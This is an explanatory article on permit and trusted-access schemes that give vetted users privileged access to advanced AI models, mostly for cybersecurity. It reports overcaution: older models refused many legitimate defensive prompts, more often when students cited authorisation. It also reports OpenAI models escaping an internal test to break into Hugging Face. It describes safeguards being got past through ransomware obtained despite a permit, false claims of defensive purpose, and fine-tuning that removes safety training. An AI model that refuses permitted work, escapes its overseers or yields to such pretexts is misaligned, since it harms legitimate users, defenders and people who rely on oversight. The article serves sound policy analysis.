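# Developer permit schemes for privileged access to advanced AI models

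## What a developer permit is and what it unlocks

A developer permit scheme lets a vetted person or organisation use an advanced AI model in ways closed to ordinary customers, for instance with fewer safety blocks or before public release. In exchange, applicants must prove their identity, state their purpose and accept monitoring. No country has written a full scheme into law, but AI companies run detailed ones under their own contracts. The clearest examples are in computer security, where lawful testers have to do much of what criminals do.

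Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described applying for a permit. Helton does red-team work, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its consent to find weak points. In April 2026 Helton asked Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to pick out interesting patterns in the new configuration options for Git hooks (small scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically). Claude Code refused, and the error message linked to an application form, which Helton filled in. A few days later Anthropic approved the account for dual-use security work (work useful for both protection and attack), but kept its ban on writing ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. Fintable (2026) posted a similar approval notice from September that covers a single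 organisation's account number, so a user who signs in under another organisation will still have requests blocked.

Helton obtained a permit, which is a revocable permission for privileged access, tied to a named holder and to conditions. Privileged access means using a model in ways that its provider does not allow ordinary customers to use it. The provider is the company that runs the model and gives others access to it. Either a provider or a government could grant a permit. A scheme that a provider runs under its own contract is called a trusted access programme, and it may have several tiers, each with its own entry conditions and unlocked uses.

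A permit's conditions can rule out applicants before anyone looks at their work. Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excludes organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and the answers after processing them. Without those records, a provider would have little to check a holder's conduct against. Written conditions also do not necessarily prevent misuse. Helton, who likened the programme to banks' know-your-customer checks, found the vetting thin and afterwards got Claude Code to write ransomware anyway. That was one person's trial of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, but it is reason enough to distinguish what a permit forbids from what the model will refuse.

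In much writing on AI law, "developer" means the firm that trains a model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call that firm the upstream developer (the EU AI Act's term is "provider") and use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another actor's model. In a developer permit, "developer" covers a wider group, which includes anyone outside the firm who builds with its model, tests it or modifies it. Helton, who modified nothing, is a developer in this sense.

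### Forms of privileged access

The mildest privilege is a higher usage limit, which lets a developer send more requests in a given time to the same model with the same safeguards (the training, filters and account rules that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks). A security team can then get through a large codebase faster. A higher limit doesn't make any single answer more dangerous, but some attacks are profitable only at scale. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of automated spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to each victim), which usage limits could make unprofitable.

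Helton received fewer safety blocks, a privilege that changes the answers themselves. How much they change depends on which requests the provider allows, and *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful scale for comparing requests. A request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities contributes little to an attack. If the user also asks for an exploit, working code that takes advantage of a flaw, the model does the main technical work. If the user then asks it to find exposed targets on the internet and run the exploit against them, the model does nearly everything. Security permits tend to allow requests in the middle of that range.

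Early access, or access to a stronger model than the public one, increases what a developer can do with everything else a permit unlocks. In March 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini told security experts that he had used the company's AI to find and exploit a critical bug in the web-publishing software Ghost, and then demonstrated another in Linux. Carlini had never found a bug in either before. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves* reports that two days later Carlini wrote to colleagues that Anthropic should not yet release Mythos, a new model he had been able to use for some weeks. Companies can use such a model to find and patch their own flaws, as Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute pointed out at a London conference. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports that Adam Beaumont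 of the UK's AI Security Institute told the same event about a model that had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a skilled professional some 20 hours. Early access gives defenders a head start only while attackers lack such a model.

Fine-tuning lets the permit holder train the model further on their own examples. Williams and colleagues stress how much society benefits from this, because the firm that trained the model rarely has the specialist knowledge to adapt it to fields such as healthcare. Fine-tuning can also increase a dangerous capability or undo safety training, even if the holder intends neither. For example, a model that had learned to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons might stop refusing. If the fine-tuning runs on the provider's servers, the provider can still shut off the fine-tuned model.

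Access to a model's internals, such as its hidden reasoning or the activity inside its network, is mainly useful to researchers who want to know how the model works and whether it is safe. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Position Paper* that too little of this access could hold back safety research when it is most useful. They also warn that exposing a model's reasoning could make the model easier to jailbreak (trick past its safeguards).

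The last kind of access is to the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Someone who has them can do all of the above in private and without asking. Privacy matters to people who handle undisclosed flaws. Antipov's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026) reports that Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security firm Crowdfense, said the company prefers to hunt for bugs and write exploits on local systems so that the material never leaves its control. Attackers like the same features. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, a hacker can strip out the safeguards and tune the model against particular targets without a provider noticing and closing the account. A provider that grants a permit to hold weights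 can later cancel the permission but cannot recall the copy.

The ranking is rough. Kembery and colleagues caution against treating access as a single continuous scale, because more access does not necessarily allow proportionally more uses, and a user can sometimes extract information about one part of a model through access to another. An old model without blocks may well be less dangerous than a new one with them.

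### Why one rule for everybody is costly

No single level of safeguards suits security work, because lawful and criminal requests often read the same, so providers cannot spare everyone the paperwork by treating all customers alike. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, explained to reporters why testers cannot simply avoid exploits. A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration, and the danger is hard to confirm without trying to exploit it. Antipov adds that the tester needs to repeat the attack after the flaw is fixed, to check whether the fix holds.

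Strict blocks stop some legitimate security work, at least on older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts that student teams had written while defending live systems against professional attackers in a national college competition. All the prompts were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of them. The rate reached 34.3 per cent for analysing malicious software and 43.8 per cent for system hardening (closing weak points that an intruder could use). The models refused 21.8 per cent of prompts in which students mentioned that they were authorised, against 11.6 per cent of the others. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers make them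 too.

Those figures count watered-down answers as refusals. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), used a narrower definition and found only 6 refusals in 648 runs that asked for exploit code, or 0.93 per cent. The rate varies widely with the setting and with what counts as a refusal, and 43.8 per cent is not a reliable estimate for the models of late 2026.

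Loose safeguards, by contrast, let attackers through. The journalists Soni and Singh reported that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches convinced models that they were doing legitimate defensive work. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request to gather files with password-like names from cloud storage and wipe the access logs, but complied when only the preamble changed.

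Anyone can type a claim of authority, so it is reasonable for a model not to rely on one. A permit replaces that claim with an account record that somebody has checked. The provider can then apply strict settings to strangers and looser ones to permit holders, instead of one compromise for both. According to Linder and colleagues, the defensive value of a model builds up across a large population of ordinary users, while a small number of highly capable attackers account for much of the damage. Separating the two groups should therefore be very useful if it can be done reliably, but the most capable attackers are presumably also the best at borrowing or inventing an identity.

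Linder and colleagues prefer to judge a request by its technical content rather than the user's stated purpose. Their method needs no vetting and would remove some of the sillier inconsistencies. They concede that it has trouble with an attacker who splits a job into many harmless-looking pieces, and they also want controls that analyze requests together. Such controls are easier to run on an account with a known owner.

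A permit can't help a defender who doesn't have one when an attack comes. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* reports that the intruders were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from an internal security test. Hugging Face's security team first turned to a leading American model, but its safeguards got in the way. The team then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 logs. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praising open models for letting the team work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue has an interest in making this argument because his business depends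 on open models, but defenders and attackers can still go elsewhere when a provider refuses them.

### Licensing the user, the firm or the model

A permit scheme licenses the user. Public debate tends to conflate this with other ways governments can intervene. They can regulate the firm that trains a model, as the EU AI Act does when it requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, or they can decide whether a model may be sold at all. Neither approach involves assessing a particular customer and what that customer wants to do.

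The categories can easily overlap, as they did in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to bar foreign governments, companies and individuals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after reports that users could get round Fable's safeguards. The order nominally restricted users, but it sorted them by nationality, without checking who they were or what they were doing, and Anthropic complied by cutting off everybody, so in effect it was a control on the models. Security experts told Scientific American (*The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*) that the order could backfire, since defenders and attackers use the same tools. The approaches can also be combined. For example, a regulator might allow a model's release on condition that the provider vets users of its most dangerous functions.

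### From "central access licensing" to working programmes

Before today's permit programmes existed, Brundage and colleagues described what they called central access licensing in a 2018 report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. Customers would use a capability on remote servers, under terms and conditions, and never receive the code. The provider could slow down suspicious volumes of use and take legal action against anyone who broke the terms. This version was open to anyone, but they separately suggested vetting for especially hazardous capabilities such as automated hacking, which should go only to organisations that met set criteria, for example established security routines or consent to random inspections. Present-day permits combine the two ideas. Brundage and colleagues also recorded two doubts that remain. Some workshop participants thought the biggest threat from AI was the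 concentration of power in a few organisations, and Brundage and colleagues left open whether people without access would build the technology themselves.

OpenAI put part of this into practice with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It kept the model on its own servers, admitted approved users, and required outside developers to seek approval for the applications they built. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the practice and set out a theory of it. The paper defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system that prevents harmful use and stops the user from getting round the controls by altering or copying the system. It separates use controls from controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls can be built into the software, as when a model refuses a request, or they can be procedural, as when a provider vets applicants. A permit is a procedural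 use control, and it achieves little without controls on modification and reproduction, because a user with a copy of the model can retrain it to drop its refusals.

Shevlane uses the chatbot DialoGPT to explain why developers should not simply publish a model and hold back the risky part. Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. Knowledge of how to build a tool can't be divided into a safe portion and a dangerous one, but a provider that keeps control of the tool can allow some uses, refuse others, and change its mind later.

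By 2024, critics had moved from debating whether to structure access to objecting that companies did it arbitrarily. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, called companies' access decisions ad hoc and opaque. They noted that OpenAI, in its safety framework, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. They wanted companies to test each model under each form of access, assess the risks of different groups of users, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access. A month later, Kembery, with Bucknall and Simpson, urged governments and international bodies to take up the same questions.

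OpenAI and Anthropic have since set up programmes that vet security professionals. Anthropic's began with a single level of access and now has three tiers, according to the company's *Real time cyber safeguards*. People in the industry told reporters in July 2026 that even verified users might get a detailed answer to a request one day and a flat refusal of the same request the next.

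## Two designs on paper: a licence for every user, and access by role

AI companies grant permits to people who ask for more than the ordinary service. Researchers have designed two other schemes. One would require a licence from everybody who uses an advanced model, much as states license drivers. The other would have providers work out which organisations can best protect everyone else, and then offer those organisations access.

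### A driving licence for AI

*The AI Driver's Licence*, which the user joshua w posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024 on behalf of a group, would make it illegal to use an advanced AI system without a licence. Applicants would spend five to twelve hours on an online course on safe and ethical use, pass an exam and show valid identification. One class of licence would cover every advanced system. It would not expire, though the proposal concedes that an expiry date might be wise while models are changing so quickly.

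An international body, perhaps the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), would write the requirements so that each government didn't have to write its own. Japan, the UK, the US and others have already written ISO's standard for manufacturing medical devices into their legislation. Independent organisations would run the courses and issue the licences, and governments would audit them. Deployers, the organisations that provide AI systems to users, would have to refuse anyone without a licence, and governments would audit them too. The scheme would be enforced largely through deployers, because officials can inspect companies far more easily than they can monitor what millions of people type.

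The proposers expect the cheapest and most convenient licences to win the most customers, and they welcome this because it would speed up adoption. But an issuer that competes on convenience has a reason to make its exam easy. The proposers acknowledge that government issuers would secure better compliance, but say they would cost more and might work slowly.

Before settling on this design, they compared four existing arrangements:

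| | Hugging Face terms of service | CITI research-ethics certificate | UK driving licence | Swiss firearm permit | Proposed AI licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements | The company | CITI, a training organisation | Government | Government | International body |
| What the applicant does | Accepts the terms | Takes a course and a test | Takes lessons, theory and practical tests, and an eye test | Shows a clean criminal record and a legitimate need | Takes an online course and test, and shows identification |
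| Background check | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Time needed | 1 to 42 minutes | About 5 hours | 3 to 6 months | Weeks to months | 5 to 12 hours |
| Cost | Free | Free to the researcher | About $2,000 | About $56 | Low |
| Validity | Permanent | 5 years | Permanent | Mostly 5 years | Permanent, unless new models require retraining |

The AI licence most resembles the CITI certificate, which many institutions require of researchers who handle data about people. PhysioNet, a collection of medical recordings at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shares patient data only with researchers who have passed the course. A course suits that setting because most of these researchers presumably mean well, and the main danger is that they don't know the rules. It might prevent some accidents with AI for the same reason. But the licence is also meant to reduce malicious use, and a fraudster can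 pass an ethics exam as easily as anyone else.

Swiss authorities, who have to worry about malice, do the reverse for firearm permits. They check the applicant's background but require no safety training. The proposers think background checks work, and cite a 15 per cent drop in homicides associated with them in the United States. They also cite Siegel and colleagues, who concluded that the most effective gun laws regulate who has legal access to guns rather than which kinds of gun people may have. The proposers take this as a reason to have one class of licence for all AI systems. It is a better argument for vetting people, which they rule out because it would cost more, take longer and make the licence less popular. The homicide figure is only a correlation, so it doesn't prove that vetting AI users would work, but the proposers themselves accept it as evidence for background checks.

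The identity check would probably do more against misuse than the course. A registry of licence holders could help investigators, as the proposers point out, and people whose names are on file have a reason to follow the rules. A registry could work without the twelve-hour course. China already makes users register under their real names.

AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under EU amendments that took effect in July, organisations that supply or deploy AI must still support their staff's understanding of it but no longer have to ensure that every individual reaches a set level. An exam for each user would restore that requirement and extend it to the whole public.

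### Which systems would need a licence

A licence for "advanced" AI needs a definition of "advanced". The proposers suggest using the EU AI Act's high-risk category, because it would be more concrete for policymakers than a definition based on general intelligence.

That category covers particular uses of AI, such as the European Commission's examples of software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Those systems can do serious harm by treating people unfairly, but a misuse licence is meant to stop a different group of users. A recruiter with a CV sorter would need a licence, while somebody who asked a general chatbot to write ransomware might not, because general-purpose models fall under separate rules in the Act. The exemptions mean that the same model could also require a licence in one office but not in another. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's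 *High-level summary of the AI Act*, a system in one of the listed areas can fall outside the category if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment, unless it profiles individuals.

The timing is also awkward. The obligations for high-risk uses begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys begin in August 2028.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks would be a closer match, since they cover very capable or widely used models. But many people would then need a licence to use a mainstream chatbot for ordinary tasks like drafting emails. The proposal lists the choice of category among the points to reconsider. A narrower scheme could require a licence only for dangerous functions and leave the rest of the model open, as trusted access programmes do.

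### Coercion and capture

A LessWrong commenter objected to licensing altogether, arguing that any licence is ultimately a threat of force against people who disobey. The commenter said governments had already made this mistake with cryptography, where the rules only covered exports. The commenter also doubted that a licence would test expertise, and predicted that committees and pressure groups would write arbitrary requirements, that businesses would use them against competitors, and that an international body would give China and Russia a vote on what software people could have.

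The argument about force applies equally to driving licences, so it shows only that a government needs a good reason before it demands a licence. Capture is the more serious worry, and the proposers concede that some occupational licences, such as those for florists, mainly restrict entry and raise prices.

The best reply is that someone already decides who may use the most capable models. The Axios newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity* described selective access in June 2026 as a "new power center" in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A company can have commercial reasons for refusing an applicant, while a public body could at least publish its criteria and hear appeals. This reply is a good defence of a permit for a few dangerous capabilities, but a much weaker defence of licensing everyone, because that proposal would create a gatekeeper that ordinary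 users of ordinary models do not face now.

### Access according to who can defend

The alternative, differential access, starts with the organisations that a model could help to protect. The term comes from a May 2025 report by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Two of them, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), explain in *Beyond Glasswing* that the "differential" is the gap between attackers and defenders, which society should try to make as large as possible. That requires getting a model to defenders, including those who would never have applied, as well as keeping it away from attackers.

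The framework offers three approaches on a spectrum. Under Promote Access, the provider makes a capability widely available, for instance by publishing a model's weights or giving defenders discounts and technical help. Under Manage Access, it verifies its customers and unlocks different capabilities for different groups. Under Deny by Default, it gives access only to a handful of defenders, and may require even them to use the model at secured terminals. It can still help those without access, for example by running a test attack like one a hostile state might attempt and telling the target what it found.

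The provider chooses among these approaches mainly by measuring what the model can do. Capability is only a stand-in for risk, but researchers have not yet built good enough models of who might attack whom to estimate risk directly. The framework borrows a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) through apprentice, practitioner and expert to 6 (the skills of a well-resourced state). The provider scores the model in several areas, such as finding software flaws or avoiding detection, and uses the highest score.

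The provider then has to adjust for circumstances. Software that customers build around a model can let it carry out attacks it could not manage alone, which is a reason for more caution. Safeguards can reduce the skill that ordinary users get from the model. If open models already match a capability, restricting it achieves little, and the provider may do better to promote it among defenders. The framework reserves Deny by Default for the top of the scale, such as a model that would give a small criminal group the skills of a state, but it sets no exact cut-offs. Two providers with equally capable models could reasonably choose different approaches.

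In May 2025 the researchers thought that Promote Access probably suited much of the existing AI ecosystem, but that judgement soon stopped fitting the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. That seems to put Mythos at expert level or higher in at least one area. Anthropic first restricted the model to selected organisations. In June it announced a Mythos-class model for the general public. Axios reported that the company had added safeguards against hacking, so the public could use less of the model's skill in that field.

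### Three kinds of defender

After deciding how selective to be, the provider judges candidates on their maturity and criticality. Maturity means how well an organisation secures its own systems and whether it has the staff to put an AI tool to use. Criticality means how much the rest of society or the internet depends on the organisation. Every candidate for advanced capabilities should also meet baseline conditions, such as no history of malicious behaviour, no major regulatory violations, a way of overseeing its own use of AI and a record of resolving security incidents.

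Keystone defenders score high on both counts. They include makers of operating systems, large cloud companies, major security vendors and government agencies that specialise in computer security. If Apple, for example, fixes a flaw before releasing its software, the flaw never reaches the customers using its roughly 2.35 billion active devices.

Low-maturity critical actors matter just as much but are less able to use what a provider might give them. Many power companies run control systems designed decades ago, keep them isolated from outside networks, and have few people who understand AI. They also may not need a model that finds new software flaws. The researchers examined five attacks or campaigns against infrastructure and judged that bad configuration was the main problem in all of them, though software flaws contributed to two. The intruders who hit Colonial Pipeline, an American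 fuel company, in 2021 exploited a remote-access system without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity beyond a password). A tool that lists every device on a network and spots unsafe settings could be more useful to such a company than Mythos. The framework therefore steers much of the access towards the security vendors that already serve these operators. This also eases a conflict in its rules, since an operator with weak security might fail the baseline conditions despite being a high priority for help.

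The third group, force multipliers, consists of independent researchers, participants in bug bounty programmes (which pay people for reporting flaws), universities and similar bodies. Few of them run anything critical, but they have the skills to find flaws in widely used software. They are numerous and scattered, which makes them hard to oversee. Under the framework, they are expected to be among the first to lose access if a model becomes sharply more capable or misuse increases. An independent researcher could therefore lose a permit without breaking its conditions.

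### From categories to working schemes

The researchers worked through several example schemes to show how these choices fit together. Scheme A, an accelerator for companies that make security products for critical infrastructure, follows Promote Access. Providers would give many established vendors and startups early access, higher usage limits and perhaps permission to fine-tune. Governments would pay for realistic test systems and let companies run pilots under relaxed rules. Identity checks would be light, presumably because tools for spotting strange network traffic or unsafe settings are less useful to attackers than exploits. A permit alone does little to solve the main difficulty, which is getting a finished product into a power station.

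Scheme B is much closer to the permit that Helton obtained. It follows Manage Access and would serve potentially tens of thousands of security researchers. A filter would block requests from most users for dual-use work, such as writing a working demonstration of an exploit. Authorised researchers would go through know-your-customer checks at sign-up, prove their identity again whenever they used the advanced functions, and accept more detailed logging. In the framework's sample tiers, people like them could demonstrate an exploit but could not get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. The most trusted organisations would face minimal safeguards.

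The scheme depends on a filter that recognises dual-use requests and resists jailbreaks. Providers would also have to accept some legal risk, because they might be liable for what a researcher did with an exploit. The framework suggests that governments specify which capabilities providers may unlock and protect them from liability if they keep adequate safeguards. Helton got Claude Code to produce ransomware, which shows why those safeguards would need testing.

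Scheme C applies Manage Access to a much smaller group, a "rapid response force" of keystone defenders. They would use a strong model to find flaws in their own software before release, instead of waiting for millions of customers to install a patch afterwards. If the model was also dangerous in another field, such as biology, the provider could try to remove those abilities to prevent a dishonest employee at one of the firms from exploiting them. Governments might have to assure members that they would not face an antitrust case for working together, without giving large firms an unfair advantage over smaller ones. Ee and Kraprayoon liken the scheme to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos. Several of the organisations the researchers had named became partners in that project.

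### What access leaves undone

Restricting a model to chosen defenders gives them only a short head start. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models are about eight months behind the best closed ones. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. If those estimates are right, defenders have well under a year to find and fix many flaws and distribute the repairs.

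Access to a model helps mainly with finding flaws. Hospitals and utilities run their systems around the clock and can't stop to install every patch, so learning of flaws faster may leave them worse off unless somebody also helps them decide which ones matter. Cost is another obstacle, since Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt. They add that every organisation with privileged access becomes a target for thieves who want the same capability, so a provider's security depends partly on that of its permit holders.

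These criticisms deserve some weight because Ee and Kraprayoon helped devise differential access and still support it. They propose using the head start to turn models into tools that a hospital or water company can use, and to send engineers to install them. They want governments to coordinate and help pay for this, since vendors have little reason to build products for small, fragmented markets. The European Commission has related plans. With the EU's cybersecurity agency, it intends to draw up a blueprint for secure access to advanced AI for cybersecurity and set up a platform where organisations in energy, health and other critical sectors can test AI tools safely.

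### Need, responsibility and traceability

Differential access was designed for computer security and leaves most decisions to providers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a scheme for all uses of AI, with public bodies in charge. The first tier, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone can download and use anonymously. The second, for research and development, adds registration, identity checks and usage records as capability rises. The third contains the most powerful systems and those whose failure would have the most serious consequences, and their weights would not be available for public download.

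To use a third-tier system, an organisation would need a legitimate reason and would have to accept responsibility for what it did. The provider would identify the users, log their activity and be able to cut them off. The stated need would justify access, someone could check the log to see whether that need was genuine, and the organisation would answer for it if it was not. But Toh and Jain don't say what evidence would establish a legitimate need, which applicants would most want to know.

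They are more exact about how to classify a system. An assessor assigns it a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four measures: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest tier wins:

T = max(C, A, D, S)

Suppose a company offers a homework assistant for general education. That purpose suggests tier 1, but if tests show tier 2 capability, the assistant goes into tier 2, because a harmless declared purpose cannot lower the tier set by its capability. An agent of moderate capability can reach tier 3 if it acts for long periods without human checkpoints.

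The rule is sometimes too cautious. Toh and Jain put any system offered for operational use in fields such as aviation or financial markets in tier 3. A small, unremarkable model that a bank used for trading would face the same controls as a frontier model. The EU's high-risk category has a similar problem, because a sensitive field of use doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous in the hands of a criminal.

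They also express the permitted breadth of access as a calculation. Let X run from 0, for no access, to 1, for anonymous downloads by anyone, and let R(X) be the expected risk for a given system. If the regulator sets a limit L on risk, the broadest access it should allow, in simplified notation, is:

B = max{X : R(X) ≤ L}

In words, the regulator widens access as far as it can without pushing the risk over the limit. Risk rises with X because broader access leaves the provider with less control, and with none at X = 1. Toh and Jain support this with experiments on open-weight models, including one in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for under $200. They give no method for measuring R, so a regulator could adopt the principle but could not yet calculate how much access to allow.

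Toh and Jain prefer to have independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, classify models, rather than leaving classification to providers or to fixed legal thresholds. They admit that restricting frontier models concentrates power and that some firms will publish weights regardless.

### Whom each design would let in

The three schemes would treat a bug hunter with no employer differently. The AI driver's licence selects for training and a confirmed identity, so the bug hunter could get one in a weekend. Toh and Jain's scheme selects for need and for an organisation that can answer for the user, so the bug hunter would probably have to find a university or company to sponsor the work. Differential access selects for the capacity to protect others, and would admit the bug hunter as a force multiplier, but with less assurance of keeping access than Apple would have.

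The only computer administrator at a small hospital clearly needs help with security but has little time to experiment. A licence would require that person to take a course, and would give the hospital a model that nobody there could use well. Under differential access, the most sensible offer might be a better product from the company that already handles the hospital's security, rather than a permit.

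A careful criminal with a clean record and a valid passport would pass the licence exam. Traceability might deter them, or help the police afterwards. Vetting defenders would probably keep them out of the most selective schemes, though they could still get in with a password lost by someone at an approved firm.

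## OpenAI: from verified organisations to Daybreak

OpenAI's permit scheme began as an identity check. In April 2025 the company introduced Verified Organization status for customers of its API, the interface that outside developers' software uses to send requests to a model. Someone at the organisation had to present a government-issued ID, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that each ID could verify only one organisation. Verified organisations could use OpenAI's most advanced models. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) reported that the aim was to reduce unsafe use.

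An ID check identifies a customer but reveals little about what they plan to do, and some customers resented having to take one. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer worried that a partner company might lose their biometric data to hackers or auction it in a bankruptcy. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, another customer complained that the scanner had accepted their ID but OpenAI still refused access, gave no reason and allowed no second attempt.

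OpenAI has since widened the check. Under its *API Organization Verification* rules as of August 2026, OpenAI may compare a business's details with registration or tax records and ask how the business plans to use the models. Some applicants may be able to retry or appeal, but OpenAI's staff will not override or explain a result.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

Purpose became more important as the models got better at hacking. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models could pose a high cybersecurity risk and said it planned to offer defenders tiered access to stronger capabilities (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk*, 2025). GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that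 the model could fully automate an attack, but added stricter safeguards as a precaution (Fortune, 2026).

Those safeguards included automated filters that checked for signs of hacking. The filters might disrupt some lawful work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Under Trusted Access for Cyber, launched the same day, individuals who verified their identity faced fewer blocks. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. Permit holders still could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malicious software, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

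On 14 April OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled software without the source code. Only permit holders in the highest tiers could use it. The programmer Willison (2026) found the announcement difficult to follow. An ordinary permit required a photo of a government ID, which the identity-verification company Persona processed. Holders who wanted GPT-5.4-Cyber had to make a further request and give more proof that they were defenders.

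### "Democratized access"

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out three principles for the programme. Under "iterative deployment", the company releases systems carefully and adjusts its models and safeguards as it learns about their benefits and risks. "Ecosystem resilience" covers other help for defenders, such as grants and contributions to open-source security. Under "democratized access", the principle that governs permits, OpenAI wants to make its defensive tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse, without choosing arbitrarily who gets them. It proposes to use clear, objective criteria, such as know-your-customer and identity checks, and to automate the decisions over time.

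There is a good case for an automated check. It costs little per applicant, so a provider can afford to run it for a small water company or a lone researcher as well as for a bank. It also doesn't depend on whether the applicant knows anyone at OpenAI.

The most objective criteria, such as a valid passport, are not the most informative, so OpenAI asks for more than identity. Its current help page lists risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" among the factors it weighs. That ability resembles criticality in the differential access framework, and assessing it requires judgement. OpenAI gives no threshold or scoring method, so applicants can't work out in advance whether they would qualify.

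### From fewer refusals to stronger models

OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for its higher tier, in a limited preview on 7 May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines, but with a Trusted Access permit the same model writes and documents the exploit. The user then asks the model to test the exploit on a live target. GPT-5.5 refuses even with the permit, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and uses it to break into a test service.

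The preview was hardly more capable than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had mainly trained it to be more permissive. The full version followed on 22 June and scored 85.6 per cent on the security benchmark CyberGym, against 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI.

By then Trusted Access was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider suite of security products. On 10 August the company divided access into two tiers, Blue for most defensive work and Red for advanced research such as developing exploits.

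How much each tier helps depends on which safeguards it removes. Some refusals come from separate filters that screen requests before or while the model works on them, and others from the model's own training. Blue removed the filters for GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading general model, but left its training alone. For Red, OpenAI trained another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each combination completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

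| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

A Blue permit was nearly useless for this kind of work. However, the test did not include the ordinary defensive tasks Blue is meant for, such as analysing malicious software or checking a patch, and the announcement gives no equivalent figures for them.

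One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Stolen cookies can let an intruder into somebody's accounts without a password, so a thief could use the tool as well as a security tester. In May OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards would continue to block. At the Red tier, whether a request counts as theft or testing evidently depends largely on whether the user has permission.

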